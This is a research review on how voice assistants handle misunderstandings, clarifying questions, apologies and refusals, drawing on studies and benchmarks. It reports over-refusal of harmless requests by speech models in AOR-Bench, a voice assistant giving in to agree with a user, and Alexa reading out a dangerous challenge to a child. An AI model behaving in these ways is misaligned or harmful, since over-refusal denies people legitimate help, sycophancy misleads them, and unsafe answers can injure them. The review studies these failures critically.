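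Galbraith also replaced the key part of a request with nonsense syllables, as in "Play the song *tatata*". The assistants most often took the syllables literally, 14 times out of 60. They searched the web 11 times and, going by the published totals, asked for the missing information only about seven times.

In a survey of 50 English speakers and 50 Spanish speakers, respondents overall found requests for the missing information the most acceptable response and web searches among the least acceptable. The English speakers also preferred an admission of misunderstanding to most alternatives. Respondents were judging sample dialogues, so they spent no time answering the assistant's questions. People who have to answer three a day might find them less acceptable.

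One researcher spoke all the test requests to software that predates the current voice models, so the percentages are out of date, but the test would be easy to repeat on a new assistant. Pauses and background noise in a home make it hard to tell what an assistant is reacting to. In this test, however, the same "huh?" followed similar questions, and the two assistants handled it very differently.

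### When any speech can set the assistant off

A family can talk fairly freely between requests to an Echo because it waits for a wake word, but people near a phone in voice mode have to be more careful. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, studied this in two sets of French recordings. One has 100 encounters from 2022 between museum visitors and Pepper, a humanoid robot. The other has 11 recordings from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while doing something else, such as playing cards. The article analyses one encounter from the museum and two from the newer set.

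Pepper replied to anything it recognised as speech. When a visitor called Tom said goodbye, Pepper asked whether he had to leave. He said yes and apologised, and they wished each other a good day. Pepper then asked the same question again. Tom said goodbye again with "salut", which can mean "bye" or "hi", and Pepper answered "hello". He and his companion Ana gave up and walked out while it was still talking.

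Before that, Tom and Ana had found a way to talk to each other without setting Pepper off. When Tom spoke to Pepper, he leaned towards it and talked louder and more slowly. When he spoke with Ana, he turned away and they both lowered their voices. Rudaz and colleagues call such exchanges aside sequences, because people design them so that the machine won't detect them. When someone makes an ordinary private remark at a table, by contrast, the others can hear it but understand that it isn't meant for them.

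Cédric, a beginner at the card game, held a phone running Advanced Voice Mode and asked it how to play. When he asked how many cards each player should get, his friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". The assistant said that players generally start with ten. Another player whispered "ten cards?", and Guillaume mouthed "trois" again and shook his head. Cédric then told the assistant they wanted to play with three.

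Guillaume knew the right number for their game but kept it from the assistant, apparently because saying it aloud might have triggered a reply. When people have to whisper to avoid triggering an assistant, it misses facts that would have saved it from asking a question. For example, if someone asks about painkillers and their partner whispers "you had two at lunch", the assistant misses the information that matters most to its answer.

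In the third case, a woman with macular degeneration, whom the researchers call Emma, was using a voice assistant for the first time. She pointed the phone's camera at a newspaper and asked Advanced Voice Mode to read it in French. As people do when someone reads to them, she gave backchannels such as "yes" and "okay". Five times, the assistant started its next sentence, broke off and started again, sometimes after praising her "yes" with "exactly!" A whispered "yes" did not interrupt it.

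One of these interruptions cut off a question. The assistant had warned Emma that it might not see the page properly if she had moved the camera, and she said "absolutely". It started to ask "do you want me to", stopped, said "perfect", and summarised the article. It may have taken her "absolutely" as the answer to a question she never heard. Emma soon had to explain that she wanted the article read aloud, not summarised.

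After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as people do when they have made a slip. She made no more listening sounds in the remaining minutes of the recording, and the interruptions stopped. Her whispered response hadn't led to an interruption either, so this recording gives better evidence than most that her audible responses were the cause.

The comparison between the robot and the phone is weaker. The card players whispered and mouthed words, while Tom and Ana mostly just turned away. Better microphones may make people work harder to avoid being heard, but the two situations also differed in other ways. Tom was standing in front of a robot that picked up speech poorly, while the players were sitting around a phone in a quiet room, and one of them was Rudaz, who knew what the recording was for. So Rudaz and colleagues don't claim that people generally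 have to work harder to avoid being heard by newer assistants.

### What full-duplex models could change

When Rudaz and colleagues wrote their article, almost no products used full-duplex systems. A model such as GPT-Live should help most with Emma's problem, because it can treat "okay" as a backchannel and keep reading.

A voice assistant has to tell whether "okay" is an acknowledgement or part of an interruption. Suppose an assistant in a pair of glasses says, "You can take two more, but only if your last dose was over six hours ago," and the wearer says "okay" straight after "two more". The assistant should finish the sentence, because the warning is in the second half. If the wearer says "okay, stop", it should stop. An assistant that treats all speech as an interruption would stop correctly in the second case but might cut off the warning in the first. If it ignores short responses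 too readily, it could talk over a real objection.

Full-duplex speech helps the card players less. The assistant might respond to remarks meant for somebody else, and listening continuously doesn't help a model identify whom a remark is for. A person at the table could work it out from where Guillaume was looking, but an assistant with only a microphone would have to rely on the words, the voices and what had just happened. More sensitive microphones could make this problem worse by picking up whispers that earlier devices missed.

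People would also need time to notice the improvement. Emma learned within a few minutes to stay quiet, and people may keep that habit after an update makes it unnecessary. Recordings from the first weeks with a full-duplex assistant could therefore understate how well it handles ordinary talk. Researchers could measure the effect of the new design by having the same people play the same card game with both kinds of model, in random order.

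### Who has to repeat themselves most

Small differences in how well a device recognises people's speech can add up over a day. Suppose it fails on 10 percent of one person's requests and 30 percent of another's, and both repeat each failed request until it works. Over 20 requests, the first person needs about two repeats and the second between eight and nine. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is optimistic if an accent caused the failure.

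Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups, including Black Americans. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems made an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The study measured transcription errors, and an assistant can sometimes act correctly on an imperfect transcript, so the gap in how often people must repeat requests could be larger or smaller. The systems have also changed since then. The University of Washington notes that people with regional accents and non-native speakers also have trouble with smart speakers.

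Children have higher voices than adults, and their sentences contain more pauses, restarts and grammatical slips. Mavrina and colleagues point out that better recognition of individual words wouldn't solve all of these problems, because a child may also leave out context that the assistant needs, as did the boy who wanted something to do with his mother and sister.

For some people, the main problem is that the assistant cuts them off. People with dementia tend to pause more often and for longer in the middle of a sentence. Research reviewed by Rudaz and colleagues found that these short pauses often caused voice assistants to start talking, which frustrated the users. In another study they review, a companion robot that used a large language model both interrupted older adults and replied late. Someone who stutters may have a silent block in the middle of a word, which a silence timer can't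 distinguish from the end of a turn.

Besides waiting longer, the assistant could recover better after cutting in. If someone says "What's the phone number for" and pauses, "For who?" lets them continue from where they stopped, while "Sorry, I didn't understand" makes them start again and risk pausing again. The assistant should ask this kind of question after interrupting by mistake, but shouldn't interrupt in order to ask it, since a person searching for a name may only need another second.

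Recordings from homes probably understate the inequality, because people whom a device rarely understands are likely to stop using it and so drop out of the data. A developer who looks only at failures per request could see the average improve because these people left. Counting how many people in each group stop using the assistant would help reveal the problem, though people also stop for other reasons, such as privacy.

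### Acting on answers that should have come with a warning

Wrong answers that sound right are more dangerous than repeated apologies, which are at least obvious to the user. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people ask Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant medical questions and then say what they would do (*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, 2018). Participants were able to decide on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those, the action could have caused some harm, including 27 in which it could have been fatal.

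Alexa led to significantly fewer potentially harmful actions, but mostly because it failed to answer. *Can the Use of Siri, Alexa, and Google Assistant for Medical Information* (2019), a journal review of the study, gives Alexa's failure rate as 91.9 percent. The review reports this as 125 of 394 tasks, which would be 32 percent. The percentage would be right if Alexa had received 136 of the tasks. That would leave about 11 answers, too few to judge how safe its answers were. Siri completed the most tasks, partly because it usually displayed a list of web pages for the user to choose from.

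The participants were acting out most of the problems, so they may have been less careful than someone with a real illness. But they were all native English speakers, which probably made their speech easier for the assistants to interpret. The products are now outdated, so the 29 percent figure shouldn't be applied to current voice modes. The method would still suit current voice modes, because it records what people would do after hearing an answer.

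In a follow-up experiment with 32 people, Bickmore (2021) tested two possible safeguards. Participants who heard a disclaimer telling them to talk to a doctor first were more likely to say they would do so. Those who heard the assistant correctly paraphrase their question were more likely to say they would follow its advice. That could be a problem, since the questions were already known to produce potentially harmful answers, and an assistant can paraphrase a question correctly and still give an unsafe answer.

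BBC News and other outlets reported the best-known case of too little caution in December 2021. A ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa for a challenge, and it gave her one it had found on the web, which was to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. This can cause electric shocks and fires. Her mother was there and stepped in, and Amazon said it had fixed the error.

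Alexa had interpreted the girl's request correctly, so asking her to repeat or confirm it would have made no difference. It needed to check whether the suggested challenge was safe before reading it out. The incident shows that this failure could happen in a shipped product, but news reports can't show how often it did, because they don't cover requests that produce a harmless challenge.

Newer assistants compose more of their own answers, which brings a different risk that they will change an answer to agree with the user. When Cédric asked Advanced Voice Mode about the cards, it told him that ten was a good number to start with. When he said that his friend preferred three, it called three "perfect". Either number may be fine in a card game, and one short exchange can't show how often the assistant gives way like this. But someone who heard only the second reply would have no reason to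 suspect the assistant had just recommended ten. If the question were about tablets, three could be a normal dose and ten an overdose.

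## Experiments on the wording of questions, apologies and refusals

When Alexa apologized at the Mother's Day dinner, the family kept repeating the word that had caused the trouble. They got their quiz after Alexa asked one specific question. A recording of one dinner can't show whether other families would react the same way. Researchers can test this by comparing how people respond to several versions of a reply.

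In *System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol (2024) reviewed 36 papers published between 2002 and 2023 on what happens after a spoken system misunderstands a request or can't interpret it. They sorted the systems' responses into six kinds, and some papers covered more than one.

| Kind | What the system does | Example | Papers |
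|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Admits the error, or ignores it and carries on | "I don't understand" | 15 |
| Ask | Has the user repeat, rephrase or add something | "For what time?" | 13 |
| Social | Apologises, jokes or offers compensation | "I'm sorry" | 9 |
| Solve | Offers options, or wording that will work | "You can say 'play the quiz'" | 8 |
| Information | Explains what went wrong | "It is noisy around here" | 3 |
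| Disclosure | States that it is a computer and what it can and can't do | "I'm a computer program and can't read small print" | 0 |

"Confirmation" has an unusual meaning here, and does not involve reading back a request and waiting for a yes.

The two least studied kinds, explanation and disclosure, matter most for the question about the pills. The reply "I can only see half the label" both explains the trouble and discloses a limit, but only three papers tested explanations and none tested disclosure. The review also covers only failures of understanding, so evidence on refusing a request that the system understood has to come from elsewhere.

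Alghamdi and colleagues sorted users' responses into five kinds:

- **Clarification** (18 papers) means repeating or rewording the request.
- **Information adjustment** (11) means adding, dropping or correcting details.
- **Modulation** (8) means speaking more slowly, loudly or clearly.
- **System-centric strategies** (8) rely on knowing how the system works, such as saying "start over" or switching to a touchscreen.
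- **User adaptation** (7) covers everything else, from turning down background noise to swearing or giving up.

Users often repeat themselves or change their voice, although these tactics are among the least successful. What the system says influences which tactic they try, but only eight of the papers looked at this.

In 30 of the 36 papers, each person used the system in a single session, and in 16 a hidden researcher operated a mock-up. Single-session studies can compare two apologies, but they can't show how people react to the better one after hearing it many times.

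### Clarifying questions and unchecked answers

Clarifying questions can change how carefully users check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people using a text chat. Half got an answer immediately, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first. Everyone worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. In two of the three, the answer broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers asked participants to compare each answer with the requirements but didn't mention mistakes.

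In the smart lock task, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week. One clarifying question was whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. The faulty answer matched that choice but gave a two-week delivery time.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s | Yes |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
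| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the mistake when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported having noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% | No |

The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their trust in the assistant or the usefulness of its answers, so a developer who measured only those ratings would have missed the change in how people checked.

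People who answered questions accepted more faulty answers and more correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 24 percentage points for them and 22 for people who weren't asked questions, so by this measure they could tell good answers from bad about as well as the other group. Some of the increase in acceptance is reasonable, since an answer that follows someone's preferences gives them less reason to ask for changes. People who answered questions also noticed and named fewer mistakes, but those differences could be due to chance.

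A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence of harm. Participants named the mistake 23 percent of the time when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 37 percent of the time when it was in the part that neither question had covered. The second rate is almost exactly the same as that of people who had answered no questions. The questions seem to have made people less watchful mainly about the subjects they covered.

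The effect may come from tailoring the answer rather than from asking the question. The answer followed the participant's own choice on the parts of a decision that a question had covered, and a random choice on the other parts. People may read more closely when a recommendation doesn't reflect what they want. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations, though an assistant that asks a question will normally tailor its answer as well.

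The same thing could happen with the pills. The assistant asks, "When did you last take some?", the wearer says, "About noon", and the assistant replies, "That's long enough ago, so yes, take two." The assistant has used the answer correctly but still hasn't read the strength of the tablets. Because they have just discussed the dose, the wearer may feel that the assistant has dealt with it. The assistant could add "but I can't read the strength", which takes 2.4 seconds and tells the wearer what it still doesn't know.

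If the experiment were run in speech, its answers of about 200 words would take 80 seconds to hear, and participants would have to remember the requirements instead of seeing them on the screen beside the answer. They would probably check less and catch fewer mistakes whether or not the assistant had asked a question, so asking one could not reduce their checking by as much. But the feeling that the assistant has understood comes from the exchange itself, so there is no obvious reason for it to depend on text. The nearest spoken counterpart, Bickmore's finding that a correct paraphrase made people more willing to follow medical advice, supports this.

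### Which questions people like

Most ratings of the wording of clarifying questions come from search engines. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed two collections of questions that Microsoft's Bing displayed with clickable answers. They concluded that people were more satisfied with questions about a specific aspect of the search, such as "What would you like to know about this monitor?", than with generic ones such as "What are you trying to do?"

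This fits the preference for specific repair requests in the 12 languages that Dingemanse and colleagues studied, so it may well hold for speech. The search data are weak evidence, though. One collection contains only 22 different questions. Every label for "What are you trying to do?" was "good" in that collection and none were in the other, so the question's low rank comes from combining two opposite results.

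The finding about the number of options is less likely to carry over to speech. In the smaller collection, the share of "good" ratings rose from 65 percent with two clickable answers to 85 percent with five. Three or more also did better in the larger collection. On a screen, people can take in five options almost at a glance. If each option is three words long, an assistant needs 2.4 seconds to read out two and six seconds to read out five, and the listener has to remember the early ones while hearing the rest. A spoken assistant might do better to offer the two most likely options and add "or something else?" so that the user can name another.

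### Corrections and apologies

An assistant that realises it has made a mistake can correct it before the user complains. *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (Cuadra, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that people thought much better of a voice assistant that corrected itself after an error. A correction when there had been no error could make them think worse of it, but this harm was smaller than the benefit of correcting a real error. People who had recently experienced an error also valued self-correction more, even if the assistant hadn't corrected that error.

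Whether an assistant should correct itself when it has a doubt also depends on how often its doubts are justified. Suppose a needed correction improves a user's opinion of the assistant twice as much as a needless one damages it. Corrections then improve opinion on average only if more than a third of them follow real mistakes. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time needs a good way of detecting its errors to reach that proportion. A needless correction can also do worse than annoy the user, for example if it replaces the right dose with a wrong one.

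*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) compared agents' spoken apologies for mistakes in an online study with 37 people. Participants found agents that apologised sincerely and accepted the blame more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. With so few participants, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

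An assistant that accepts the blame may also help users decide what to try next. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested apologies from text chatbots, and about 12 percent of reactions to factual errors blamed people, for instance for unclear input. A user who wrongly takes the blame may reword a request that was fine. Users who hear "I misheard the name" know to repeat it, while those who hear "I can't open that app" know that trying again won't help.

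Researchers sometimes test wording that is long for speech. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023), the assistant's apology for a shopping mistake ran to 29 words and took nearly 12 seconds. It began with regret for the inconvenience and ended with an admission that such items sometimes confuse the assistant. The useful part was in the middle: "I confused the items because there are multiple items for this keyword." With those words, the assistant accepts the blame and tells the shopper to be more specific in under five seconds. Nobody seems to have compared the short version with the full one. The rest may make the apology sound sincere enough to justify the extra time, but it would have to do so every time the assistant picked the wrong item.

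The wider evidence on apologies is mixed. Alghamdi and colleagues cite three papers that suggest apologies do little and three that found clear benefits. In one experiment they describe, a robot seemed more intelligent when it ignored its failure and just said "OK" than when it apologised or tried to solve the problem. That may suit a game, where the player can see what went wrong, but a person who asked for a 15-minute timer and got 50 minutes would be worse off hearing only "OK".

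Jokes are riskier than apologies. In another experiment in the review, people preferred a smart speaker that said "I'm sorry" to one that said "My IQ is still recharging", and the joke backfired especially when the speaker had misunderstood them. In *Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy During Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants* (Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues, 2023), 30 people talked to four joking assistants and a neutral one. The jokes repaired the conversations, and people found the aggressive humour funniest. But a person's own style of humour didn't clearly predict which assistant they preferred, so developers couldn't easily use it to choose jokes for each user.

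### How firmly to refuse

An apology fits when the assistant has failed, but when it refuses because the request is wrong, the refusal implies criticism of the person who asked. Politeness theory calls this a threat to the person's "face", their wish for others to approve of them. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether the strength of that criticism should match the seriousness of the request.

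Their 58 participants watched subtitled videos in which Pepper, the humanoid robot from the museum recordings, taught two students the game Battleship. One student left the room, and the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a mild challenge ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response, in varying orders.

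Participants rated the harshness of each response on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was about right. For the hint, the average rating of the mild challenge was probably between 50 and 58, and participants rated the rebuke clearly too harsh. For the wallet, they rated the rebuke about right, and there was weak evidence that they found the challenge not harsh enough. Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made people like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err on the gentle side.

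Another reason to avoid rebukes is that an assistant is often wrong about why someone is asking. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen may be trying to avoid an overdose. A rebuke would insult that person, while "I can't judge that safely" would only be unhelpful. In a shared room, other people would hear the rebuke too.

The experiment doesn't show how either response compares with an ordinary refusal. "I can't look in her wallet" takes 2.4 seconds, less than half as long as the mild challenge, and contains no criticism beyond the refusal itself. It is also clearer, because a student could answer "Are you sure?" with "Yes" and expect Pepper to look. A speaker with no face or gestures could hint at disapproval only through its words and voice, so a user might mistake the question for a real request for confirmation.

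### When "which one?" sounds like yes

Many robot systems ask a clarifying question as soon as they detect an ambiguity, and check whether the action is allowed only after they know exactly what the person means. A robot told to destroy a computer may therefore ask, "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" and then refuse to destroy either. The listener doesn't know that the robot hasn't yet checked whether the action is allowed. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect one another to be relevant in conversation and to ask for no more than its purpose requires. A robot that won't destroy either computer has no use for the answer, so listeners naturally take the question to mean that it will destroy one.

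A group at the Colorado School of Mines ran a series of experiments to test whether a robot's clarifying question changes what people consider permissible. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018), 47 people read about a robot with some ethical training and two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined ordering the robot to do so and being asked whether they meant the left or the right one, and rated it again.

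Participants' estimate of how permissible the robot would consider damaging the computer rose from 3.1 to 4.6, and their expectation that it would comply rose from 4.1 to 5.2. More surprisingly, their own rating of how permissible the damage would be rose from 2.4 to 3.8. They may have begun to think that damaging the computer was acceptable, or they may have inferred that the computers weren't important after all, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

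Everyone in that experiment read the same exchange, so the ratings might have changed merely because people answered the questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, added a control group. Of 60 people, 31 read the exchange about destroying a computer and 29 read one in which the person asked the robot to inspect it. The exchanges were again presented as text. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group. The Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't, were about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for participants' own view. Both are very strong evidence that the groups differed, but they don't measure the size of the difference.

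Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the test with speech. Their 58 participants, 29 in each group, watched a video in which someone asked the robot Pepper to "inspect" or "knock over" a computer, and Pepper asked which computer they meant. Participants rated what they thought the robot would permit and what they themselves would permit. Both ratings changed more in the "knock over" group, by about one standard deviation. This is a large effect, but with so few participants the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

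In both controlled experiments, the groups differed in the person's command as well as the robot's question. Hearing someone calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer might itself suggest that the computer doesn't matter. Jackson and Williams mention this possibility, and they kept the command the same in their next experiment to address it.

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), 80 people each watched one of two subtitled videos. In both, a man alone in an office decides that he deserves a bonus and asks the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the question considered the theft more permissible than people who saw the refusal did, and they thought the robot would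 too. The evidence was much stronger for the effect on the robot's supposed view (a Bayes factor of about 12,900) than for the effect on people's own view (19). The refusal also made the robot seem more intelligent and its response more appropriate.

So the person's order can't explain the difference. But the experiment had no group in which the robot said nothing, or refused without calling the act forbidden, so the question may have weakened people's objection to stealing, or the explained refusal may have strengthened it. This uncertainty matters a good deal for conclusions about people's own morals, where the evidence is also weaker. It hardly matters for conclusions about the view people attribute to the robot, since a developer wants users to know what the robot will do.

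The video with the question also ended before Pepper could refuse. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), the journal version, concedes that a later refusal might reduce the difference, but argues that some would remain because refusing to steal the green box doesn't rule out stealing the red one. That is plausible but untested. Participants also watched someone else make the request, because it would have been unethical to make them ask for a theft themselves.

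Asking a question doesn't always suggest willingness. In the Battleship experiment, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" didn't make looking in the wallet seem any more permissible than the rebuke did. That question casts doubt on the action, whereas "Which one?" implies that it will go ahead. Similarly, an assistant could reasonably ask "When did you last take some?" before refusing, because it needs the answer to decide, but "The 500-milligram ones or the 650s?" would sound much more as if it were about to agree.

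### Checking before asking

Jackson and Williams built their alternative into a robot control system called DIARC. When an instruction could mean several things, the program simulates each meaning and discards any that would be forbidden or impossible. If several remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, the robot states its assumption and acts. If none remain, it refuses and explains why. For example, if a person says "get the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile to touch, the robot says it assumes the person means the plastic one, explains that it can't get the fragile one, and starts moving.

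The same order of steps would suit a smart speaker. If a stranger calls "unlock the door" through a window, the speaker shouldn't ask "Front or back?" and then refuse. Under the rule for when to ask, that question would waste time. Judging by the robot experiments, it would also mislead the stranger, and anyone else listening, about what the speaker is willing to do.

Assuming that the user means the only permitted option is riskier. Suppose someone says "order more of these" in front of two bottles, and the assistant is allowed to order only the vitamins. The reply "Ordering the vitamins. I can't order the codeine" is quick and clear, but the person may not want vitamins. It also names the codeine aloud, which "I can't order the other one" would avoid. Jackson and Williams accept that a robot should ask for confirmation when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. If the user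 can cancel the order, announcing the assumption is probably enough, provided the user is still there to hear it.

Refusals can also be too long. Pepper's sentence about the cash boxes repeats the reason for each box and takes nearly 12 seconds at an ordinary pace. The journal version suggests "I cannot steal because it is forbidden", which takes under three. A vague instruction such as "take the thing to the place" could have hundreds of meanings to check, and reading out even ten would be impractical. Jackson and Williams suggest naming the unclear words instead, or offering two or three likely meanings and "something else".

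### Whether text results carry over

The robot experiments are unusual in allowing a comparison of text with speech. Jackson and Williams (2019) compared the ratings from their video with those from the earlier written version. Among people who saw or read the troubling question, the data were about three times more likely if the medium made no difference than if it did. This is modest evidence that listeners and readers draw the same conclusion from the question "which one?"

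The two versions differed in more than the medium, however. In the written version, people imagined giving the order to an unspecified robot, while the video showed someone else giving it to Pepper. The action also changed from destroying a computer to knocking one over, which sounds less serious. These differences could have hidden an effect of the medium if they pushed the ratings the other way. Neither version involved a smart speaker, which couldn't physically carry out such an order. Jackson and Williams leave open whether assistants such as Siri have the same effect.

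Still, there is good reason to expect this result to carry over to speech when others don't. People draw the inference from what the question presupposes, which is the same whether they read the question or hear it. Results about checking an answer or choosing among five options depend on being able to look back at the text, so they are a poor guide to speech. Preferences for longer apologies are also doubtful in speech, because a listener can't skip ahead as a reader can.

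A direct test would give the same replies to one group as text and to another as audio without subtitles, then ask both groups what the assistant will do next. Repeating the test with the sound of a running tap would show which refusals people still understand when they miss a word. For example, someone who mishears "can't" in "I can't steal" could still work out that the answer was no if the assistant added "because it's forbidden", which takes just over a second to say.

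## Tests of speech models on refusing, asking and taking turns

In the experiments on wording, researchers wrote the replies themselves, so the results can't show how a speech model would respond on its own. Benchmarks test this by playing the same recordings to many models and scoring their responses, but most cover only one skill. Some measure how often a model refuses, and others measure how quickly it stops talking when a user interrupts. A developer who wants to know how a model responds when a user interrupts a refusal has to combine results from several tests.

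### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The question "What's the quickest way to smash this window and get inside?" sounds like a burglar's on its own, but with a siren and a firefighter's radio in the background, it is more likely to be part of a rescue. A transcript would leave out the siren, but a speech model that takes in the audio directly might be able to use it.

Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, tested whether models use such clues. They wrote scripts for 50 scenes about farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They had the video generator Sora 2 produce each scene, and kept only the soundtrack. Google's Gemini 3 then proposed sentences that would sound harmful alone but innocent in the scene, and the researchers revised them. Four language models read each sentence with a description of its scene and voted on whether the combination was harmless.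 A synthetic voice read ten of the approved sentences for each scene, which made 500 recordings. (Changing the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000, but these changes had no consistent effect.)

Each model received the sentences alone, when it should refuse, and over the soundtrack, when a refusal counts as over-refusal. Yang and colleagues published a score that combines the two refusal rates, and the figures below for speech alone are calculated from it.

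| Model | Refused speech alone | Refused with harmless background |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 57% | 45% |
| Step-Audio 2 | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 48% | 38% |
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-Audio-mini | 26% | 20% |
| MiMo-Audio | 41% | 18% |
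| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |

OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused about as often overall with sirens and crowds in the background as without them. GPT-Audio-mini has a low over-refusal rate mainly because it rarely refuses anything, including the sentences it should refuse. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio have the largest gaps between the two columns. They may have interpreted the scenes correctly, or the noise may have kept them from recognizing the harmful words, and these rates can't show which.

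The cooking scenes are the closest to a kitchen speaker's surroundings. GPT-Audio refused 21 of the 40 cooking recordings and Kimi-Audio refused one. The recordings came from only four scenes, so a different four could give quite different results.

Over-refusal fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, apparently because the models could use the information better in words than in sound. A prompt that told the models to work out the setting before answering also cut GPT-Audio's over-refusal from 43 to 18 percent. But the published comparison covers only the harmless recordings, so the prompt may also have made models comply with harmful requests more often. Working out the setting also takes time, which a firefighter may not have. A prompt that stressed strict ethical guidelines raised refusal rates, in some cases to as high as 100 percent.

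DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judged which responses were refusals. It was instructed to count statements of inability such as "I cannot see", so an assistant that admitted it couldn't tell what was happening would score the same as one that lectured the firefighter. A clarifying question such as "Is someone trapped inside?" would probably not count as a refusal, and neither would a useless answer. The over-refusal rates therefore show how often models refused or said they were unable to do something, but not how helpful their other responses were. Three people checked 50 of the recordings and judged about 95 percent harmless in context, so the recordings seem suitable for testing over-refusal.

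AOR-Bench also treats every background sound as genuine, though an intruder could play a siren on a phone. Training a model only to score well on this benchmark might make the model easier to fool.

### Safety scores for GPT-Live

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult prompts. For the synthetic set, it generated requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The real set came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. The maximum score is 1, and higher is safer. Each cell below gives the older model's score first.

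| Subject | Synthetic prompts | Real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.82 |

GPT-Live-1 improved on illicit behaviour with both synthetic and real prompts, but on mental health and emotional reliance it improved only with synthetic ones. Its score on real prompts about emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though the fall was not statistically significant. Real conversations are harder to handle than synthetic prompts that state the problem clearly. OpenAI notes that they are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe responses.

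The comparison probably overstates the new model's safety gains. OpenAI built the real set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode responded less than ideally, and designed the synthetic set to target its existing models' likely weak points. A new model with different weaknesses would tend to score better on these prompts even if it were no safer overall. The scores are decent evidence that OpenAI fixed many known faults, but OpenAI warns that they don't reflect safety in ordinary use.

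The card gives no over-refusal rate. A model that declined every question about drugs could score very well on illicit behaviour and still be useless to the wearer with the pill bottle. To show whether the model that scored 0.97 also refuses harmless requests, OpenAI would need to publish results for harmless requests that sound like harmful ones.

The scores also seem to leave out timing and tone. For the real prompts, OpenAI describes transcribing the user's audio, generating a response and evaluating whether that response is safe. It doesn't mention rating how soon the reply began, whether it cut the user off or how the voice sounded. If graders judged only the words, a reply to someone in distress would score the same whether it came in a kind voice after they finished or in a bored voice while they were still struggling to speak. Emotional reliance may depend even more on the voice,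 since an affectionate tone could encourage attachment even when the words look harmless in a transcript. OpenAI has separate safeguards that can interrupt a conversation, but they don't address how an ordinary reply should sound.

### How models phrase a refusal

The words of a spoken refusal often come from a text model, either in a chained system or in the backend of a system like GPT-Live. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 text models the same 200 harmful prompts and classified their responses. The models declined in 77 percent of cases.

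About 90 percent of these refusals were explicit. None contained a hedge, and only about 3 percent gave a reason before refusing. Seventy percent gave a moral reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, 6 percent cited the model's rules, 1 percent claimed inability and 23 percent gave no reason. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90 percent in models from early 2024 to between 0 and 4 percent by early 2026.

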